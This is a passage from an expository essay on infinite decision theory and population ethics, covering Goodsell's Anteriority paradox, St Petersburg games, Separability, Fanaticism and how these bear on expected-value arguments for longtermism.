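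However, the view requires us to care about which coins produce a result. Russell compares two sequences of fair coin tosses that are identical except that one begins with an extra coin. If Stochastic Equivalence fails here, it can matter morally which sequence determines how many people live. He accepts that the principle may fail in other cases. For example, a promise to save a child from malaria if an infinitely sharp dart hits one particular point might be better than nothing, even though the probability of success is zero. But the coin gambles have no prizes of probability zero.

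Goodsell adds a practical difficulty with giving up Stochastic Equivalence. Suppose you can play a St Petersburg game or replace its first toss with the toss of a spare coin. By Stochastic Equivalence, the options are equally good. Without it, you have to ask how the spare coin would have landed if you had used it. If it would have landed the same way as the original coin, both options always have the same payoff. If the two tosses are independent, the difference between the payoffs has no well-defined expected value, and it is unclear how the options compare. Goodsell admits that Stochastic Equivalence isn't much help outside idealised cases either, because a tiny bias in one coin would make the games unequal.

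### Denying that anyone faces such prospects

The puzzle would matter less if nobody could face a gamble with no upper limit on its payoff. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey dismissed the St Petersburg game, arguing that anyone who offers it "is pretending to have an indefinitely large bank". Jeffrey recognised that value might increase steadily with years of happy life, but nobody can guarantee an unlimited number of those either.

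Goodsell replies that the game doesn't require guaranteed payment, as long as the chance of payment doesn't fall too quickly as the prize grows. Suppose a player who wins a prize of 2ⁿ has a 1/*n* chance of being paid. The expected value is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., which exceeds every finite number. Jeffrey would have to show that the chances fall faster than this, and gave no reason to think they do. The number of happy lives is a physical quantity like the mass of gold in the universe, and it would be strange to learn from decision theory that the expected mass of gold is finite.

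Frank Hong and Martin Smith take a different approach based on knowledge. As Goodsell reports their views, whatever a person knows has probability 1 for them, and a person always knows some upper and lower limit on how well their options could turn out. Before the St Petersburg game begins, you plausibly know that the coin won't land the same way a hundred times in a row. The probability that it will is then exactly 0 for you, rather than the tiny positive number in the textbook treatment, so you have no chance of winning a prize above a certain size.

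But Goodsell replies that even if you do know this in advance, you seem to know it better once the third toss has broken the run, so it is doubtful that its probability was already 1.

Goodsell also asks us to imagine a dart thrown at a board. Suppose the dart is certain, with probability 1, to hit one of a finite set of points. You should then be willing to bet everything you have that it will, even if you could win only a chocolate bar, which is implausible. Otherwise, infinitely many separate regions of the board each have some positive probability of being hit. A gamble could then pay 1/*p* for hitting a region of probability *p*. Each region would add 1 to the expected value, which would again be infinite.

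The welfarist argument for Anteriority has a problem even if nobody ever faces such a prospect. The argument does not depend on which prospects people actually face, so it still supports a principle with false consequences.

### Counting people unequally

One can also keep Anteriority by giving up Pairwise Anonymity. Suppose that the first Jovian and the first Saturnian each have a weight of 1/2, the second of each 1/4, the third of each 1/8 and so on, and that the value of adding people is the sum of their weights. No group, however large, is worth more than 2, so every expected value is finite and depends only on each person's own chances. (C) and (D) are then equally good, as Anteriority requires. The argument fails at the step from (D) to (E), where later Jovians with smaller weights replace Saturnians. The drawback is that the first Jovian's life counts 512 times as much as the tenth's,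 though both have the same welfare.

Hong and Russell examine this kind of response in a related paradox about an infinite population that stays the same whatever happens. In their Two Teams case, a hotel's guests form a red team and a blue team. Each team has an endless series of cohorts, with 2 people in the first, 16 in the second, 512 in the third and 2 to the power *n*² in the *n*th. A coin is tossed until it lands heads.

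- **One Team Wins:** A separate coin toss selects a team. If the first heads comes on toss *n*, everyone in cohort *n* of that team gets a cake.
- **Both Teams Can Win:** Nobody gets a cake if the first toss lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss *n* + 1, everyone in cohort *n* of both teams gets a cake.

Each member of cohort *n* has a 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ chance of a cake under either option, so the options are equally good for everyone. But One Team Wins always produces more cakes:

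| First heads on toss | Cakes if One Team Wins | Cakes if Both Teams Can Win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 512 | 32 |

Rejecting Stochastic Equivalence for endless gambles doesn't help here. Each guest faces a simple gamble between a cake and nothing, and One Team Wins does better however the coins land.

Hong and Russell generalise the case into a theorem that four principles are inconsistent:

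- *Ex ante Pareto*, in a weak form: a prospect that is at least as good for each person is at least as good overall.
- *Statewise Dominance*: a prospect that is certain to turn out better is better.
- *Interpersonal Compensation*: whatever benefits a finite group might receive, some benefits to another finite group would be better overall.
- *Stochastic Compensation*: for any benefit a person might get in one event, and any event at least as probable, some benefit in the second event would be at least as good for that person.

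The theorem doesn't require adding up welfare or maximising expected value. Many egalitarian and prioritarian views satisfy Interpersonal Compensation, and so do views on which a great loss to one person outweighs any number of trivial gains to others.

Someone could reject Stochastic Compensation by ignoring sufficiently strange possibilities, such as very long runs of tails. Hong and Russell consider Namaan, a guest whose cohort lies exactly at the cutoff for which possibilities count. One Team Wins gives him a small chance of a cake, which counts. An alternative gives him a hundred cakes with twice the probability, but only after a slightly longer run of tails, so that chance doesn't count. The view therefore implies that One Team Wins is better for Namaan.

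One of the two ways to reject Interpersonal Compensation is economists' *social discounting*, which resembles the weights for Jovians and Saturnians and satisfies the other three principles. But the weights must shrink towards zero for their sum to be finite. Any benefit to one person, however small, then counts for more than giving the best possible lives to some infinite group of other people, which Hong and Russell call "rather scandalous".

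The *pure Paretian view* treats everyone alike by never letting one person's gain compensate for another's loss. One outcome is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good for every person. This view is consistent, but it provides almost no guidance. For example, it implies that saving a drowning child doesn't make the world better if the rescuer muddies their shoes. There is also little room for compromise. For outcomes in which each person gets either a cake or nothing, Hong and Russell show that any view that treats people alike and rejects such compensation implies that there is some number of people whose losses no gains to others can outweigh.

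### Bounding overall value

Unbounded utility causes many of the problems above, so one response is to put a ceiling on how good an outcome can be. Expected utilities are then always finite, and anyone who maximises them satisfies both Stochastic Dominance and the Countable Sure-Thing principle, so Lin would never make her wasted journey.

But Russell and Isaacs do not quite recommend a ceiling. The Countable Sure-Thing principle rules out unbounded utilities measured by ordinary numbers, but it allows some outcomes to be infinitely better than others. Suppose Maggie always prefers the option with the higher chance of a trip to the aquarium, and uses the chance of a trip to the park only to break ties. Her preferences satisfy the principle, even though no number of trips to the park could make up for missing the aquarium.

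They also end up unsure whether to accept the principle, because some preferences that violate it seem reasonable. In an example they take from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, Methuselah would give up a dollar for any chance, however small, of a long enough life. His preferences seem reasonable, but they can generate a St Petersburg game.

A ceiling on the value of happy lives also has an unpleasant consequence, which Goodsell illustrates with an argument from Vann McGee. Suppose *n* happy lives bring total value close to the ceiling. A coin toss will determine whether the world contains one happy person (heads) or 100*n* babies (tails). You can arrange either for the one person to get an extra chocolate bar if the coin lands heads, or for all the babies to survive, rather than only *n* of them, if it lands tails. The other 99*n* lives would add almost no value because the total is already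 so near the ceiling. The ceiling therefore implies that, for a large enough *n*, you should choose the chocolate bar.

In any case, a ceiling on value does not preserve Anteriority. Suppose one added life is worth 0.5, two are worth 0.75, three are worth 0.875 and so on, approaching 1. Russell uses an equivalent scale as an example of bounded utility. In the case of Ann and Bob, each has an even chance of existing. If a coin determines which one of them exists, exactly one life is certain, and the value is 0.5. If the coin determines whether both or neither exist, the expected value is ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 0 = 0.375. Anteriority implies that these prospects are equally good, but the first has a higher expected value.

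No other bounded scale would do better, as long as people with the same welfare count equally and we rank prospects by expected value. Suppose *k* other people are certain to exist at the same welfare level. For Anteriority to hold, the value of *k* + 1 lives must be the average of the values of *k* and *k* + 2 lives. Each additional life must then add the same amount of value, and unless that amount is zero, total value is unbounded. A bounded scale therefore rules out even Finite Anteriority, which unbounded value allows in many cases.

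## What the paradox means for arguments about the long-run future

Longtermism is the view that in many important decisions the best options are those that most improve the prospects of the far future. Goodsell does not discuss longtermism in the 2021 *Analysis* paper, but Russell and Wilkinson later worked out how results of this kind affect the arguments for it.

### The expected-value argument

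Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, identifies three moral premises that philosophers have used to argue for longtermism:

- *Impartiality*: the value of a life does not depend on when or where someone lives it.
- *Additivity*: one outcome is at least as good as another if and only if the total value of the lives in it is at least as great.
- *Expected value theory*: the best prospects are those with the highest expected value.

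The argument also needs the empirical premises that the future could contain an enormous number of people with good lives, and that some of our actions slightly change the probability that those people will exist or live well.

Suppose a charity can either save 1,000 lives for sure or reduce the risk of human extinction by one in ten billion. Suppose also that if humanity survives, there will be 10¹⁶ additional good lives, each adding as much value as a life saved now. The expected value of reducing the risk is then 10⁻¹⁰ × 10¹⁶ = 1,000,000 lives, a thousand times that of the alternative, even though the effort will almost certainly make no difference. A critic could dispute the estimates, since saving the 1,000 would be better if the reduction in risk were smaller than one in ten trillion.

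The paradox does not refute this argument as long as the expected values are finite. Neither Anteriority nor Separability (the principle that adding the same unaffected background to two prospects never changes which is better) is among the argument's premises. Ranking prospects by finite expected values is consistent with both Stochastic Dominance and Anteriority, as in the shortened game with Jovians and Saturnians. More generally, Goodsell says in the dissertation that no very significant problems arise if every prospect has a well-defined expected utility.

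The paradox matters more to someone who doubts expected value theory and wants another reason to prefer a small chance of a very good outcome. It also matters if the expected value of the future is not finite.

### Fanaticism and Separability

*Fanaticism* is the thesis that, for any finite good and any non-zero probability, there is a larger finite good such that having that probability of getting it is better than getting the first good for certain. This contradicts the common suspicion that some probabilities are too small to justify a large sacrifice, so Fanaticism would rule out a general objection to long shots. It doesn't settle the charity's choice, since it implies only that some number of future lives would be enough, and 10¹⁶ might be too few. Someone who rejects Fanaticism could still choose the long shot if they think that only much smaller probabilities are negligible.

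Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, show how hard Fanaticism is to avoid. You are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then offers a hundred years in exchange for making that chance 0.1% smaller, and so on. Each swap looks like an improvement. But after 50,000 swaps, you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and will almost certainly get no extra life. To avoid Fanaticism, we must either deny that "better than" is transitive or accept what they call timidity, the view that in some cases no increase in a prize, however large, can make up for a slight loss of probability.

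They argue that timidity makes our choices depend on remote events in implausible ways. Their examples involve huge differences in numbers and probabilities, but the reasoning also works with small ones. Suppose there is a 51% chance that 1,000 happy people will exist in a distant galaxy, whatever we do. Here, we can choose between two projects that might each create 1,000 happy lives.

| | Probability 51% | Probability 49% |
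|---|---|---|
| Distant galaxy | 1,000 | 0 |
| First project | 1,000 | 0 |
| Second project | 0 | 1,000 |
| First project and distant galaxy | 2,000 | 0 |
| Second project and distant galaxy | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Considered alone, the first project is better, because it has a higher chance of the same result. By Separability, it is still better when we include the distant galaxy. So if only the number of happy lives matters, a 51% chance of 2,000 lives is better than 1,000 for sure. The same reasoning shows that a 26% chance of 4,000 is better than a 51% chance of 2,000. After 35 such steps, we reach a less than one-in-ten-billion chance of about 34 trillion lives, which is still better than 1,000 lives for sure. A one-in-ten-billion chance of 10¹⁶ lives is better still. This supports the charity's long shot without assuming expected value theory.

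### Russell's proof that Separability fails

Russell shows that this argument has an inconsistent premise. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane first proved the underlying result, and Goodsell applied it to population ethics. Russell adapts their proofs.

Suppose again that only the number of happy lives matters. Lottery W is a St Petersburg game that creates 2, 4, 8, ... happy lives with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, .... Lotteries X and Y each create 1, 3, 7, ... happy lives with the same probabilities. By Stochastic Dominance, W is better than X and better than Y.

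Now let one sequence of coin tosses and a separate bonus coin determine all three results. Each column of the table gives the bonus coin's result and the first toss in the main sequence to land heads. The pattern continues without end.

| | Heads, 1 | Heads, 2 | Heads, 3 | Tails, 1 | Tails, 2 | Tails, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
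| X + Y | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| W + W | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

If one lottery takes place here and another in a distant galaxy, Separability implies that W + W is better than X + W, because W is better than X. It also implies that X + W is better than X + Y, because W is better than Y. So W + W is better than X + Y. But both pairs create the same number of lives however the coins land, so neither can be better. Separability and Stochastic Dominance are therefore inconsistent if only numbers matter.

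We could keep Separability by denying that only numbers matter. In one of Russell's models, the value in each region of the universe has an upper limit, so once a galaxy is close enough to its limit, no number of extra happy lives there can make up for a large loss in another galaxy. Both principles hold in this model, but Fanaticism is false because total value is also limited. Russell proves that, given some modest further assumptions, Fanaticism is false on every view that keeps both principles. Unrestricted Separability is therefore a reason to reject Fanaticism.

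### What restricted principles can support

Beckstead and Thomas's argument doesn't need unrestricted Separability, because every prospect in the example of the two projects has only finitely many possible outcomes. Russell calls the principle limited to such prospects "Simple Separability". It is consistent with Stochastic Dominance and still leads to Fanaticism.

It is harder to say why anyone should believe Simple Separability. The natural reason is that distant events can't matter to a choice that leaves them unchanged, but this is equally a reason to accept the unrestricted principle, which is false if only numbers matter. Russell leaves open whether Simple Separability is true.

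Russell also derives a form of Fanaticism from a different pair of restricted principles: the ordinary Sure-Thing principle, and the principle that adding a *fixed* distant outcome never changes which prospect is better. If someone prefers one happy life for sure to an even chance of none or two, they must have the matching preference when we add any number of unhappy lives to every outcome. Each further unhappy life must then matter more than the last, so there is no limit to how bad things can get. A tiny risk of enough suffering is then worse than a large certain loss. With some auxiliary assumptions, Russell proves that Fanaticism must be true about great goods, great harms, or both.

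Russell, in a 2021 draft that Goodsell quotes, says that arguments from restricted principles "don't have nearly the same immediate grip" as those from the sweeping versions. Russell does not know whether Fanaticism is true, and finds every consistent view very strange. Goodsell's conclusion is similarly limited. The failure of Anteriority and related principles puts "some pressure" on unbounded utility, because some of the most natural arguments for it no longer work. Other arguments survive, such as the one based on a choice between a chocolate bar and the lives of 99*n* babies, which does not rely on Anteriority.

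### Separability for independent backgrounds

In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson proposes instead that separability should apply only when the background is probabilistically independent of the options, so that learning how one turned out would give you no information about the other. Separability would then not apply to W, X and Y, because the same coins determine all three, or to Planetary Prospects, where a single button can trigger both gambles.

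But it exempts the example of the two projects too, since the distant people exist exactly when the first project succeeds. Wilkinson therefore needs another argument for Fanaticism, and adapts one from Tarsney. Suppose the value of the rest of the universe is extremely uncertain and independent of the charity's choice. For any level of total value, saving 1,000 people determines whether the total reaches that level only if the rest of the universe falls short of it by 1,000 lives or fewer. The long shot does so if it succeeds and the rest falls short by anything up to 10¹⁶ lives, a range ten trillion times as wide. If the uncertainty is spread widely enough, the extra width more than makes up for the one-in-ten-billion chance of success.

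With the background included, the long shot is more likely to reach any given level of total value, so it is better by Stochastic Dominance. The restricted Separability principle implies that it is also better without the background. By the same method, the option with the higher expected value is better whenever two options have different finite expected values. This result is more useful to longtermists than Fanaticism alone because it supports expected value theory.

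Wilkinson considers several reasons to accept this restricted principle but not the full one:

- **Consistency.** Stochastic Dominance and transitivity are more compelling than Separability, so we should keep only as much of Separability as they allow. Wilkinson accepts this reason.
- **Attitudes to risk.** Adding a correlated gamble can double a bet, while adding an opposed one hedges it, so perhaps correlated backgrounds should matter. Wilkinson rejects this reason because the restricted principle leads to almost complete neutrality about risk, which leaves little room for that thought.
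- **The Countable Sure-Thing principle.** This would support the restriction, but Wilkinson rejects it because it contradicts Fanaticism and Stochastic Dominance together.
- **The Sure, Same-But-Shifted Thing principle.** This weaker principle applies only if, whatever we learn, we face the same pair of options with a constant added to every value. If one option is better in each case, it is better overall. Wilkinson accepts this principle, on the grounds that adding a constant leaves all the differences in value unchanged.

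The appeal to consistency is weak by itself because it would support Simple Separability equally well. Wilkinson objects that Simple Separability would let our choices depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played a St Petersburg game, and that it would rarely apply in practice, because our uncertainty about distant events usually covers infinitely many possible values.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the Same-But-Shifted principle. This principle does not apply to the coin games that refute the Countable Sure-Thing principle, where the options differ from case to case by more than a constant. But applying it still means drawing a conclusion about a whole prospect from an infinite list of separate comparisons, the kind of inference that failed for Anteriority. Wilkinson knows of no conflict between the restricted Separability principle, Fanaticism and Stochastic Dominance, but does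 not prove that they are consistent.

### When the future has no finite expected value

Realistic uncertainty about how long humanity will survive can produce a St Petersburg game. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, points out that the expected length of the future can be infinite even if we are certain that it will end. Suppose the annual risk of extinction is constant, but we think it equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1%. Risks between 0.5% and 1% contribute about 69 years to the expected length. Risks between 0.25% and 0.5% are half as likely but let humanity last twice as long on average, so they add another 69. Each further halving of the risk adds the same amount, so the total is infinite.

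Wilkinson argues that the expected value of the future may be undefined, which is worse than being infinite. One argument is that someone might someday play a game with an undefined expected value, and any non-zero probability of this makes the expected value of the whole future undefined. Wilkinson doesn't find this decisive, since we may know that nobody will ever play such a game.

The main argument uses a model of a future too distant for our evidence to support specific predictions. In this model, life spreads to many clusters, perhaps in different galaxies. The expansion of the universe eventually isolates them, so no ordinary disaster can destroy them all. Each year, every cluster has some chance of dying out and at least as great a chance of founding another.

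Suppose these chances are equal and there is one cluster to begin with. Life will then eventually die out with probability 1. But the expected number of clusters remains one in every future year, so the expected total number of cluster-years is infinite. We also don't know whether life in these clusters will be good or bad on average. The possible good futures contribute +∞ to the expected value and the bad ones contribute −∞, and there is no correct way to add these.

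Wilkinson replaces this model with a simpler distribution, the *Aquila game*, that behaves the same way. In this game, a future at least 100 times as good or bad is only about ten times less likely. The expected value is undefined even if good futures are more likely than bad ones.

Under expected value theory alone, no option would then be better than any other. Saving a child would be no better than doing nothing, and two identical prospects would not even be equally good. The three moral premises would no longer support longtermism or any other practical conclusion.

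The model is speculative, since endless growth may be physically impossible and some disaster might be able to destroy every cluster at once. Wilkinson replies that we can't be certain of either, and that any non-zero probability of the model is enough. That is a fair reply to someone who accepts expected value theory, on which every possibility counts. But it won't persuade someone who ignores sufficiently improbable models, or who thinks we know some upper limit on the value of the future. Goodsell finds it plausible that our actions have undefined expected utilities, but thinks this is partly a question for physics.

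### Extending expected value theory

One response is to compare two options by the expected difference between them, pairing the worst result of one with the worst of the other, the median with the median, and so on. If saving a child leaves the rest of the future unchanged, every pair differs by one life, so saving the child is better. But Wilkinson shows that this method fails for extinction risk, where the options differ in their probability of leading to an Aquila game.

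Under Wilkinson's own proposal, *Invariant Value Theory*, we order the possible results of a prospect from worst to best, cut off the same small probability at each end, and calculate the expected value of what remains. If this expected value approaches a fixed number as the cuts shrink towards zero, that number is the value of the prospect. The symmetrical Aquila game has value 0, because its good and bad results always cancel. To compare two prospects that have no such value, we make the same cuts to both and see how the difference between their expected values changes as the cuts shrink.

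This repair makes the case for longtermism more extreme. If good futures are more likely than bad ones, the benefit of even a slight increase in the chance of survival grows without limit as the cuts shrink. The charity's one-in-ten-billion reduction in extinction risk would then be better than saving any finite number of people today. If bad futures are more likely, the same reduction is worse than doing nothing, and no finite number of lives saved today could make up for it. The choice would therefore depend on which kind of future is more likely, which is very hard to know.

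Invariant Value Theory also violates *Independence*, the principle that mixing each of two prospects with the same chance of a third never changes which of the two is better. Wilkinson replies that any theory that satisfies Independence here must violate some other very plausible condition. Another objection is that cutting both ends equally is arbitrary. Wilkinson answers that only equal cuts give every symmetrical prospect the value at its centre.

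Even this theory might fail under more complicated models of the future. Wilkinson allows that we may then have a strong argument for giving up risk neutrality. A utility function that flattens quickly enough for both very good and very bad futures would make every expected utility in the Aquila cases finite. The weight the far future deserves would then depend on the shape of that function.

Ord tries to keep unbounded value by using *hyperreal numbers*, which include many infinite numbers. To evaluate a prospect, we add up the contributions of results worth at most 1, then of those worth at most 2, and so on. Ord treats the infinite list of totals as a single number. One such number is definitely larger than another if its totals are larger from some point on. A 50% chance of a St Petersburg game is then worth half as much as the game, whereas ordinary expected value theory gives both the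 value ∞.

However, this method fails to rank the improved game, which pays 3, 5, 9... instead of 2, 4, 8..., above the original. If we count only prizes of at most 8, the original game scores 3 and the improved one 2.75, because the prize of 9 is left out. If we count prizes of at most 9, the scores are 3 and 3.875. The game with the higher score keeps changing as the limit rises, and Ord treats such comparisons as indeterminate, although the improved game is better by Stochastic Dominance. Goodsell's ranking with caps avoids this problem because it does not leave out the larger prizes.
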